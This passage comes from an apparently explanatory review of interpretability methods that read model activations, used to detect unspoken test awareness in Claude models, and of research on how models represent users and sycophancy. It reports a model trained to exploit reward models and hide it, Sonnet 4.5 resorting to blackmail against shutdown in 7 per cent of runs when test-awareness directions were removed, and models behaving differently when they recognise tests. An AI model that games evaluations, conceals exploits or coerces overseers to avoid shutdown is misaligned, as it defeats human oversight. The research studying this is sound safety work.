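where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

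An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because its training inputs never included activations from a later layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to read texts that broke off at a random point and list what a language model would be attending to there. They fine-tuned the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these lists, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. At each step of the main training loop, the verbalizer described a batch of activations and the reconstructor turned the descriptions back into activations. Gradient descent moved the reconstructor's output closer to the originals, while reinforcement learning, with −‖h − AR(z)‖² as the reward, made the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that reconstructed well. A KL penalty, like the one in RLHF, helped keep the text readable. This training raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

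The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even meaningful to a person, so the two networks could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model writes next. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. With enough steering the rabbit disappeared,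 and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. An automated investigator with the autoencoder could work out the cause of this behaviour without access to the training data, while a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. An autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned reward models, but one for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. Researchers can therefore miss a state by choosing the wrong layer.

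### The Jacobian lens

Training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute, and so does running it, since each activation requires about 500 tokens of text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduces a method that needs less compute, the *Jacobian lens*. It lists the words that an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later on.

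Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and let h(final, t′) be the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. A small change in the first causes some change in the second. The matrix that records these effects is a Jacobian, and the lens uses its average over token positions and a thousand prompts:

J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t.

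To read an activation h from that layer, the researchers compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h)).

Here W is the model's own matrix for scoring its vocabulary, norm is its usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The reading consists of the highest-ranked words.

The average matters because a direction can affect a word for reasons specific to one text. Suppose a nudge along one direction raises the score of "fake" by 2 in each of three contexts, and a nudge along another changes it by +6, −5 and −1. The second direction has the larger effect in the first context, but its average effect is zero, so only the first counts as a representation of "fake".

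In one audit that Gurnee and colleagues describe, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 made-up search results about Anthropic. The model ignored them in its answer and didn't explain why. While it was reading the results, the lens's top words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that it took the results for an attempt to manipulate it.

A list of words is limited because each entry is a single token and the list doesn't show how its entries are related. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words. If "manager", "test" and "report" all ranked highly during the migration, the manager might be about to read a report on a test, or the model might be representing the whole request for a report as a test. The lists are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that well-practised skills, such as continuing a text in its own language,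 can bypass the representations that the lens picks out, so a learned habit of writing reassuring reports might bypass them too.

### Activation oracles

The third method lets researchers ask questions about an activation directly. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the *activation oracle*, a copy of the model with a small set of additional trained weights. The oracle receives an activation in its first layer, along with a question such as whether the model believes someone is evaluating it.

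Training an oracle requires activations for which the answers are already known. In one example from the data that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for their own oracles, a user tells the assistant to work a logical paradox about quantum mechanics into its next reply, then asks something general. Given an activation from this exchange, the oracle has to answer that the assistant engages the user with paradoxes. Researchers hope that an oracle trained on many such cases will also answer other kinds of questions.

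However, an oracle can guess its answer from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes in wording raised or lowered their oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent. One oracle, asked about an activation from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, confidently answered that users had picked a certain name because it was memorable, which had nothing to do with the conversation. The verbalizer receives no question, so if it mentions a test, the idea at least did not come from the researcher. That makes the mention better evidence than a "yes" from an oracle.

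### Unverbalized awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail after it learns that an engineer is about to retire it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But the verbalizer's descriptions of the same run included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

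To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. A grader model then marked the descriptions that referred to a test, and the researchers counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one description was marked. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader model agreed with them on 97 per cent.

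By this measure, awareness exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. For comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

The comparison with real use is less reliable than it appears. A rate of 2 in 50 is consistent with a true rate of about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so an evaluation that scores just over 5 per cent isn't clearly higher. The rule for counting transcripts also magnifies small errors. If the method wrongly marked one description in a thousand, and the errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9 per cent, of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. At one error in a hundred, it would flag 39 per cent.

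The grader also counted descriptions such as "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as signs of awareness. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions. As with MMLU above, a model can recognise a test question without recognising that it is being tested.

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed when the belief should have changed. They first steered the model along a direction built from a prompt about being tested and a matched control. On all six evaluations tested, steering towards the prompt about being tested raised the measured awareness, and steering away lowered it. This is weak evidence for the measure if the activations the verbalizer read still contained the added vector, because the verbalizer would then have been describing what the researchers had added.

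Next, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like real use. For example, a GPQA problem about identifying a compound became a chatty message from someone who had just made the compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were within the noise. The rewriting removes the exam format along with the artificiality, so this check can't separate the effects of the two, which was also the problem with the probes that turned out to detect benchmark format.

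The method also misses some of the awareness that the model expresses in writing, and on the blackmail test it gave a lower rate than the model's own remarks did. It covers only fifty tokens out of several thousand, so it often misses the passage where the model mentions a test, but even the descriptions of tokens next to such remarks showed no sign of awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the scores only to compare evaluations or conditions, because they do not regard the measure as calibrated. A score of 20 per cent on an evaluation does not mean that the model gives a 20 per cent probability to being tested, or that it recognises a fifth of the tests.

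Gurnee and colleagues repeated these checks with the Jacobian lens. Their score was the average log-probability of the words "fictional" and "simulation" in the lens, minus the average for a hundred unrelated words such as "recipe" and "bicycle". The score rose and fell with steering on all six evaluations. The realistic rewrites lowered it on all 11, significantly on eight. Twelve of the 16 evaluations scored higher than ordinary Claude Code sessions.

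The two methods also agree to some extent about individual positions in a text. Out of roughly 94,000 points where Opus 4.6 began a turn, the autoencoder flagged 198 as showing unspoken awareness, and the lens score separated these from a sample of the others with an AUC of 0.853. That is too weak for a practical alarm, because a threshold that caught 80 per cent of the flagged positions and 20 per cent of the rest would raise nearly 19,000 false alarms for 158 correct ones. Both methods could also be responding to the artificial feel of a text, so their agreement does not prove either of them right.

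### Removing "fake" and "fictional"

Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a similar blackmail scenario, in which an email assistant discovers that the executive who intends to shut it down that day is having an affair. The words "fake" and "fictional" ranked highly in the lens early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. The researchers listed such words, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation", and removed the corresponding directions from the residual stream at every token, throughout the middle and later layers where the lens is informative.

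The researchers ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each with the model's activations intact, and 30 times each with the directions removed. The model never attempted blackmail in the 180 unaltered runs, but it did in 13 (7 per cent) of the 180 altered runs. If removing the directions had made no difference, and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the altered runs would be about 1 in 10,000. In some altered runs, the model reasoned about the shutdown as a real threat and concluded that blackmail was its only option.

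Removing the directions for "fictional", "hypothetical" and "experiment" gives better evidence than steering the model towards the idea of a test would, because the model was already representing those concepts. But it doesn't isolate the belief that the scenario is a test, since the removal may make the model worse at considering alternatives in general. Removing equally strong directions for unrelated words would help to rule that out.

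In 71 per cent of runs before the intervention, Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. After the intervention, it did so in 3 per cent. The experiment therefore mainly shows that awareness the model usually put into words helped keep it from blackmail. In most runs with the intervention, the model still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

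All of these checks compare averages, for instance between evaluations and real use, so they don't show whether a method can detect that the model recognised one particular prompt as a test. To check that, researchers would need to know for each response whether the model had recognised a test, which is hard to establish. Asking the model afterwards may suggest the idea to it. The source of the prompt isn't a reliable guide either, because a benchmark question can look like an ordinary request and real users sometimes test chatbots.

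Donnelly and colleagues built their section-sign model to supply this answer. They generated 164,470 documents about an invented company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. After training on these documents, Qwen3.5-27B followed the rule when its system prompt said it was an X100 model, but it also reasoned at length about whether to add the sign. The researchers had another model edit this reasoning out of sample responses while leaving the sign in, and trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions. Explicit remarks that a question looked like a test fell from 10.1 to 3.4 per cent of its reasoning, and remarks about being evaluated fell from 8.8 to 0.3 per cent. Researchers could still use the sign as a label for each response and compare it with activations from earlier in the same response.

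They then tried to predict the sign with ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens and a set of activation oracles. They built all of these from the original Qwen model, so none had information about what the sign meant. The tests used WildChat and three benchmarks: BBH, a collection of reasoning problems; EvalAwareBench, harmful requests with cues that suggest a test; and Triggers, harmful requests with placeholders that look fake. Every method did best just before the model began its reasoning, and the table gives the AUC at that point for the best version of each.

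| Prompts | Best probe | Best lens score | Best oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Even these scores are inflated, because each column shows the best of many candidates. Donnelly and colleagues also built 12 neutral directions in the same way as the probes. These directions scored close to chance on average, but the best one reached a median of about 0.69, higher than the best real probe. On BBH, the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a good score there may have little to do with awareness. When the researchers switched off the oracle's additional weights and picked the best result in the same way, the plain Qwen model scored 0.580, not far below the oracle.

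Two methods discussed earlier did particularly badly. The direction built from 16 pairs of prompts such as "real user" and "AI evaluator" had a median AUC of 0.485, even though steering along it raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5 to 41 per cent. A direction can therefore control a behaviour quite well and still be useless for predicting when it will occur. The lens score based on "fictional" and "simulation", which had agreed fairly well with the autoencoder on Opus 4.6, had a median AUC of 0.531.

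Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy setting for two reasons. Their model relies on conspicuous cues, such as the answer formats of exam questions. It is also going to express its awareness as a symbol, so some trace of that awareness has to reach the output. Awareness would presumably be harder to detect in a model that recognised a test from subtle cues and gave no outward sign.

### What the marker measures

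Whether the methods failed depends on whether the section sign is a fair label. The best argument that it is comes from changing only the system prompt. On MMLU, the model added the sign to 99.7 per cent of its answers. When the system prompt also said that nobody was currently evaluating it, the rate fell to 0.1 per cent, and on every other dataset it fell below 1 per cent. The questions and their format stayed the same, so the sign cannot simply be a response to lettered options.

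The sign mostly marks exam-like questions and largely does not track suspicion about the user's motives. Donnelly and colleagues compared it with what the original Qwen model had written about the same prompts. When the original had remarked that a question looked like a test question, the trained model added the sign 72.4 per cent of the time, against 16.5 per cent elsewhere. When the original had suspected that the user was testing it, the trained model added the sign less often than elsewhere, at 10.6 against 23.7 per cent.

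This may explain some of the poor scores. On Triggers, the original model suspected the user of testing it in 27 per cent of its answers but remarked on a test question in only 8 per cent. The trained model added the sign to 4.8 per cent of its answers. If the trained model was still suspicious, a probe that detected its suspicions perfectly would still score poorly on Triggers, because most of the suspicious responses would be labelled unaware.

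A missing sign can also mean that the rule failed to apply. In a set of simulated office scenarios that includes blackmail, the model added the sign in only 0.4 per cent of runs, even when told in the system prompt that it was being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the scenarios' format, which differs greatly from that of the training examples, and did not use these scenarios to score the methods.

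Activations may still contain a readable trace of evaluation awareness despite these results. The sign is a good label only for whether a model that has not been told otherwise recognises an exam-like question, and existing methods do not reliably recover even that. Donnelly and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model may represent tests differently from Claude. These results and Anthropic's could also both be true, since a score can be higher on average for evaluations than for real use and still be wrong about a large share of individual responses.

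### Invented details

Natural language autoencoders have their own problem, *confabulation*, in which their descriptions include false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this by comparing descriptions with the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage did not mention. Such errors were common, and further training did not make them much rarer.

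Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most of the false claims were related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference varied too much between texts to be used to check any single claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and give little weight to specific details.

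These rules come from claims about the text, which anyone can verify. Claims about what the model believes or intends can't be verified in the same way, and the rules might not apply to them. The verbalizer is a language model that was trained on many status reports. Given an activation from the migration report, it might write that a busy manager will skim the text, because that is usually true of status reports, even if the activation encoded only the genre. The claim would fit the theme and could recur at every token.

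A second method can help check the verbalizer's descriptions. In one audit, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The researchers confirmed this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

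In a similar case, the Jacobian lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned anything. Gurnee and colleagues trace this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, rather than to a plan to conceal the result. A reader who didn't know the prompt and the timing could easily have misread either output.

### Influence and effect

Even an accurate description may leave out what an auditor most needs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked two smaller models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, each question twice, once neutrally and once with some pressure towards a particular answer, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C. Sood counted a model as swayed if its answer changed to the one the pressure favoured. Sood then tested whether a simple classifier could recover three facts from the words of the verbalizer's description: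 which answer the pressure favoured, what the model answered, and whether it had been swayed.

On survey questions about opinions, the descriptions predicted the answer almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98. They predicted the direction of the pressure with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.92 where Sood could measure it. They were much worse at predicting whether the pressure had changed the answer, with an AUC of only about 0.58 to 0.60. For the two kinds of pressure that Sood examined more closely, they predicted this no better than the answer alone did.

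The activations contained more information than the descriptions did. When the pressure was a claim about what most people chose, a linear probe on the same activations scored 0.859, compared with 0.577 for the description. The gap was much smaller when the pressure was a user's stated preference (0.683 compared with 0.601). Sood points out that the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on exactly this question.

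The descriptions did better on a set of sycophancy questions, with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.92. That set contains only 32 distinct claims, and the pressure worked in 47 per cent of trials, which probably made the outcome easier to predict.

Sood suspects that training never rewarded the verbalizer for reporting whether an influence had worked. To test this, Sood added a sentence to each description saying either that the user's opinion had swayed the model or that it hadn't. The true sentence improved the reconstruction no more than the false one. But Sood ran the test on the sycophancy questions, where the descriptions had predicted the outcome fairly well, so the result doesn't directly explain the failure on the survey questions.

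In another check, Sood planted a word in every description from a swayed run and in none of the others, then asked a judge model to pick the swayed run from each pair. A judge that noticed the word would have scored 100 per cent, and guessing would have given 50. The judge was right 43 per cent of the time for Qwen and 70.5 per cent for Gemma. In any study that uses a language model to grade descriptions, a judge that finds no sign of an influence may therefore have overlooked it.

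A more basic difficulty is that an activation comes from a single run, and knowing whether pressure changed an answer requires knowing what the model would have written without it. A description of the migration agent's activations might correctly mention a manager who wants good news and a plan to write a reassuring report, even if the model would have written the same report for anyone. To find out whether the manager affected the plan, researchers would have to change the part about the manager, as they changed the rabbit to a mouse, and see whether the plan changes too.

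## How models represent the person reading

To find out whether the manager affected the agent's plan, researchers would first have to locate whatever the network represents about the manager. It might represent the manager's *traits*, such as limited knowledge of databases, the manager's current *beliefs*, such as that the overnight move went smoothly, or the manager's *aim* in opening the report, perhaps to decide whether anyone needs to step in. It might also represent the manager's *predicted reaction*, such as halting the migration after reading about the failed check.

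A reader's traits, beliefs and aims don't depend on what the model writes. Each has a single value for a given prompt, so researchers can look for it in the activations at the end of the prompt. A predicted reaction also depends on the wording. To choose between two possible reports for the same manager, the network would need to predict the manager's reaction to each before it had written either. A model can adapt to its audience using traits, beliefs and aims alone, but it needs something like these predicted reactions to choose a report by its effect on the reader.

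### Traits

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built on Viégas and Wattenberg's proposal for a dashboard in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, an early search for user traits in a language model. They looked for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight chat model from Meta. They had no real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they generated 13,900 conversations by having language models play users of each kind.

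They then added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or another attribute) in the chatbot's voice and trained linear probes on the activations at the end of that phrase. The best probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate on conversations held back from training. But the added words prompt the model for the attribute, so these probes can't show that it infers the attribute without those words. A second set of probes avoided this problem by reading the activations at the last token of the user's message. They were 91 to 96 per cent accurate, so the information was already available when the model began its answer.

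To test whether the information could affect answers, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute and steered the model in opposite directions on each question, for example towards a rich user and then a poor one. They then asked GPT-4 to match the two answers to the two kinds of user. With directions from the second set of probes, GPT-4 was right on 93 to 100 per cent of questions, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Steering sometimes changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Before steering, the model answered a question about travel to Hawaii by suggesting both direct and connecting flights. When steered towards low socioeconomic status, it replied that there were no direct flights.

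Language models playing users probably exaggerate the traits, which would make the probes look more accurate than they would be on real people. The steering shows that a strong intervention can change the text, but it doesn't show how much the text normally depends on the trait. The Hawaii answer would badly mislead a user, but a model could produce it without predicting what the user will do.

A model can also get a trait wrong. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the activations with their natural language autoencoder, the descriptions suggested that the user's first language was Russian, not English. The prompt in that case mentioned vodka, but the descriptions had referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers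 changed "vodka" to "champagne".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted the mentions of languages in the descriptions of five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The right language appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote in it, and other foreign languages hardly ever appeared. Because the prompts gave so little reason for the switch, the researchers suspected a fault in the fine-tuning data, perhaps foreign prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies. They searched the data and found matching examples.

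These faulty examples would have this effect because a network that can infer a prompt's original language from slight traces of translation will assign a higher probability to the reply. Retraining the model without them would test this explanation directly, but finding them already makes the explanation very likely.

It is less certain that the model represented a Russian *speaker*. Counting the word "Russian" can't distinguish a belief about the user from a plan to reply in Russian. The descriptions mention the user's first language, but the verbalizer might have detected only the plan and added the first language as a plausible reason for it.

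### Aims

People who show their work to a chatbot sometimes want criticism and sometimes just want acknowledgement. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) tested whether models represent this difference. In each message, the sender first either expressed pride in the work or asked for blunt criticism. The messages then ended in the same way, for example "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Kwon wrote eight versions of each opening and combined them with 60 objects.

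Kwon trained a linear probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct just before it replied, using seven pairs of openings, and tested it on the eighth. The probe scored 0.74 at layer 6 and 1.00 at layer 24. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a message but ignores their order, scored 0.48 on the same test, about chance. Probes on versions of two models trained only to predict text scored 0.99, so this ability doesn't require training on raters' preferences.

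The request for criticism was an instruction and the expression of pride was not, so the probe might have detected only the instruction. Kwon then had both senders give an instruction, with the proud sender asking the model to celebrate. The probe still scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on four models, while bag-of-words scored 0.69. In a harder test, the sender stated no aim but mentioned that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going into a portfolio. The probe scored 0.87 to 0.95 on six models, and bag-of-words scored 0.65. Some of the probe's accuracy may reflect the warmth of the birthday messages, since a probe trained on warm messages scored only 0.63 to 0.83 on neutral ones.

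The replies were much less reliable than the probe. When the sender was proud and had not asked for criticism, only 65 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's replies avoided unwanted feedback. Kwon raised this share to 98 per cent by adding a direction from a linear classifier to the activations at layer 30. Three people also judged a sample of replies without being told which were steered, and by their majority vote the share rose from 71 to 100 per cent.

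A network can therefore represent what someone wants and still write something else. Layer 24 is a clear example, because the probe was perfect there but steering barely changed the replies. Steering began to work a few layers later. Kwon points out that many features, including ones that models act on, can be read at earlier layers than those where steering works, so the delay doesn't prove that the model discarded the person's aim.

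The sender's aim clearly made some difference to the default replies, so "unused" would also be too strong a word. Qwen2.5-3B gave feedback to 35 per cent of proud senders, while the models Kwon tested gave it to 63 to 80 per cent of senders who asked for criticism. Only three of the six models had a large gap between probe and replies; the other three already respected the proud sender's wishes in 82 to 93 per cent of replies.

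A direction that simply suppressed feedback would raise the score, whether or not it had anything to do with the sender's aim. Kwon argues that the steering direction is nearly perpendicular to one built from the presence of feedback in replies, and that random directions of the same length had weaker effects. But the same steering also removed feedback that senders had asked for. In two Qwen models, the share of these senders who received it fell from 77 to 7 per cent and from 80 to 12 per cent. We'd expect this if the direction encodes "this person doesn't want criticism", but also if it just makes criticism less likely.

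A second contrast, between people who wanted sympathy and people who wanted solutions, gave a weaker result. The probe identified the person's aim with 71 to 86 per cent accuracy, but random directions changed the replies as much as the learned one. Telling a model to consider the reader can also make its replies less suited to that reader. When Kwon instructed Qwen2.5-3B to consider what the person was looking for, the share of replies that respected the proud senders' wishes fell from 65 to 45 per cent.

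### Assumptions behind sycophancy

The experimenter chose the aims of Kwon's senders. People who ask for advice often leave their aims unclear, so the model has to make assumptions about them. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe three possible "mental models" of a user before answering. On questions about personal conflicts and other requests for advice, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12 to 16 per cent of responses on average. On WildChat, the common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

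Cheng and colleagues also had models score nine assumptions about each user from 0 to 1, such as that the user wants emotional support, wants information or is right. They trained linear probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes separated high scores from low ones with an average AUC of 0.81 to 0.85, depending on which model had supplied the scores.

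GPT-4o and Gemini supplied some of those scores after reading the same prompts. A probe that predicts them shows that Llama's activations contain the information another reader would use to guess what the user wants, but not that Llama had made the guess. Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this by adding an instruction to assume either that the user was seeking emotional support or that the user was not, and doing the same for the other assumptions. All but two of the 63 probes gave significantly different scores between the two versions, although the wording differed very little.

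Steering models to assume, for example, that the user wanted validation or emotional support made their replies more validating, and steering them to assume that the user wanted information or practical help made the replies less so. The effect was consistent across steering strengths, with Spearman correlations mostly above 0.89, though a high rank correlation doesn't mean the change was large. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, steering towards the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the replies more evasive, perhaps because the model took fewer positions. Steering had little effect on whether models agreed with factual errors.

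Cheng and colleagues compared steering on assumptions with steering along directions trained on sycophancy itself. Both reduced sycophancy, but the sycophancy directions lowered the quality of replies by as much as half, as measured by a reward model, while steering on assumptions mostly preserved it. They take this as evidence that the assumptions help cause sycophantic replies, but acknowledge that another internal state could be responsible, or that the assumption directions might capture features of language that accompany the assumptions.

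If the assumptions contribute, they may come from training on human conversation. Cheng and colleagues gave people statements that seemed to invite reassurance. When participants judged what someone was seeking from another person, 94 per cent chose emotional support or reassurance. When they imagined putting the same statement to an AI, only 58 per cent expected this. The recipient was not the only difference, since the first question was about somebody else's wishes and the second was about the participant's own expectations. But in a separate task that asked about the author's intent in both cases, people again expected more information and practical help from AI than from people.

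On this account, a sycophantic model adapts its reply to the wrong kind of reader. It reassures the user as a friend might, when the user wanted an assessment. This could happen even if training did not reward flattery, although people tend to rate affirming replies highly, which would reinforce it.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested part of this account by altering models' assumptions about users. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, research papers and forum threads about how people use AI. The documents described the same tasks for every copy but varied the users' usual motive: to help others, to exploit others, to advance their own legitimate goals or simply to finish the task. Each copy came to accept its own documents' description of users' motives. A truth probe the researchers had built from statements about cities and translations also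 rated that description as truer than the alternatives.

They then repeated Cheng and colleagues' questions about users on 300 requests for advice. In the original model, the belief that a user wanted validation had a correlation of 0.31 with the amount of validation in the reply. This link is real but modest, accounting for about 10 per cent of the variation. The correlation was 0.15 in the copy trained on helpful users, 0.34 and 0.35 in the two copies with neutral motives, and −0.02 in the copy trained on exploitative users.

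The last of these copies, trained on exploitative users, assumed more than the others that users wanted validation, yet its replies were the least sycophantic. It tended to describe users as manipulative. When one user wondered whether it would be wrong not to help their husband negotiate a discount on a car repair, the original model described the user as feeling unappreciated, while this copy described an attempt at emotional leverage. Someone may be less willing to give reassurance if the request for it looks like a tactic.

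This replication covers the link between stated assumptions and replies. It did not repeat the steering, so it does not show whether Cheng and colleagues' directions would still work in the altered models. Training on exploitative users also changed more than the model's beliefs about users. For example, it lowered the model's scores on alignment tests, and some of these other changes may have broken the link.

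Kumar and colleagues included one of the rare comparisons between a person and a machine. In their game, the model could send money to another player, who could return some of it. The model was shown a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had returned little. The copy trained on exploitative users sent 8 cents on average when the other player was a person, and $7.19 when it was a random device with the same record. In a second model family the gap was smaller, at $1.50 and $3.50. A model's behaviour can depend on whether it is dealing with a person, even when the record is identical. However, the game involved money, and the person never had to read anything the model wrote.

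### How a model tracks beliefs

Evidence about how models represent people's beliefs comes mostly from stories. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues gave two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeek, stories about characters with false beliefs. Linear probes could read a character's belief separately from the true state of affairs, and the probes also worked on tasks they had not been trained on, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Zhu and colleagues also found that intervening on these representations substantially changed how well the models answered, according to *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025).

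Prakash and colleagues wanted to know how a model arrives at its answer. Suppose Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the answer is coffee. If it is about the bottle, the answer is "unknown". In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, the computation for the cup goes roughly as follows:

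1. The activations at each name and object come to contain a marker for its order of appearance. Bob and the bottle are first, Carla and the cup second. The markers are in place in layers 20 to 34.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activation at the word "coffee" contains copies of the markers for Carla and the cup, along with a marker for the drink itself, "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the network copies their markers to the last token of the prompt. Attention at that token finds the earlier token with matching markers and retrieves "second drink".
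4. The last token holds this marker in layers 34 to 52. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses the marker to look back once more and fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call this a *lookback*. The network places one copy of a marker beside the information and another where the information is needed, then matches the two copies to retrieve the information.

The best evidence for the markers comes from activation patching. The researchers wrote a second story with different drinks in which Carla and her cup came first, so that the correct answer was "tea". They then copied the activation at the last token from this story into the original one. When they copied it from a layer after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original. The activation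 copied from these layers must therefore have encoded "first drink", because if it had already contained the word "tea", the model would have answered "tea".

When the story says that Carla can observe Bob, the model uses another lookback. It forms a marker for who can see whom at that sentence, and between layers 24 and 31 later tokens use the marker to retrieve something about Bob, probably his order marker. The model then answers that Carla believes the bottle contains beer. The researchers found the same kinds of lookback in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, but all their main tests used short, simple stories that the model had answered correctly.

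Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) conclude in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that general mechanisms contribute a great deal to success on false-belief tasks, though there may also be computations specific to beliefs. They studied false beliefs mainly in Qwen2.5-14B, one of the same models, and also looked at false photographs, which show a scene as it used to be, and at tasks that don't use natural language. In the middle of the network, they found attention heads (the separate units that make up each attention layer) that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. Other heads, in later layers, retrieve the answer. Such heads could respond in much the same way to a manager who hasn't heard about the failed check and a status page that nobody has refreshed.

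### From characters to the actual reader

These mechanisms are general, which is a reason to expect them to work for readers too. If a prompt describes a manager and what the manager has seen, the network could treat the manager as another character. But Prakash and colleagues tested only characters, and readers differ from characters in important ways.

Their stories stated who could see what. An agent's instructions are unlikely to mention that the manager can't see the log, so the network would have to infer this from what it has learned about how reports reach people. The stories were also followed by a direct question about a belief, and the final lookups began only when that question arrived, whereas nobody asks the migration agent what the manager believes. The network might have everything it needs to work this out and never do so, just as Qwen2.5-3B often failed to act on an aim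 that it represented. Carla's belief also stayed the same while the model answered, but a reader's beliefs can change with each sentence of a report.

Sycophantic models give way to beliefs that users state, but they could do this without representing what the user believes. If a user suggests a wrong answer, the prompt contains that answer, and the model could just copy it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies cases in which a model abandons a correct answer to match a user's false opinion. According to the paper, earlier work had traced the opinion's influence to a band of late layers, but had not identified the individual components that carry it or tested whether those components depend on overlap between the wording of the opinion and the answer.

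An opinion is evidence whoever holds it, so *BASIL* (2025) compares a model's confidence in a claim when the prompt attributes a belief to a third party and when it attributes the same belief to the user. Suppose the model's confidence is 60 per cent when a third party holds the belief and 75 per cent when the user does. The log odds rise from 0.41 to 1.10, and the difference of 0.69 is due to who holds the belief. A similar comparison inside the network could show whether it represents the reader's beliefs differently from anyone else's.

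### Predicted reactions

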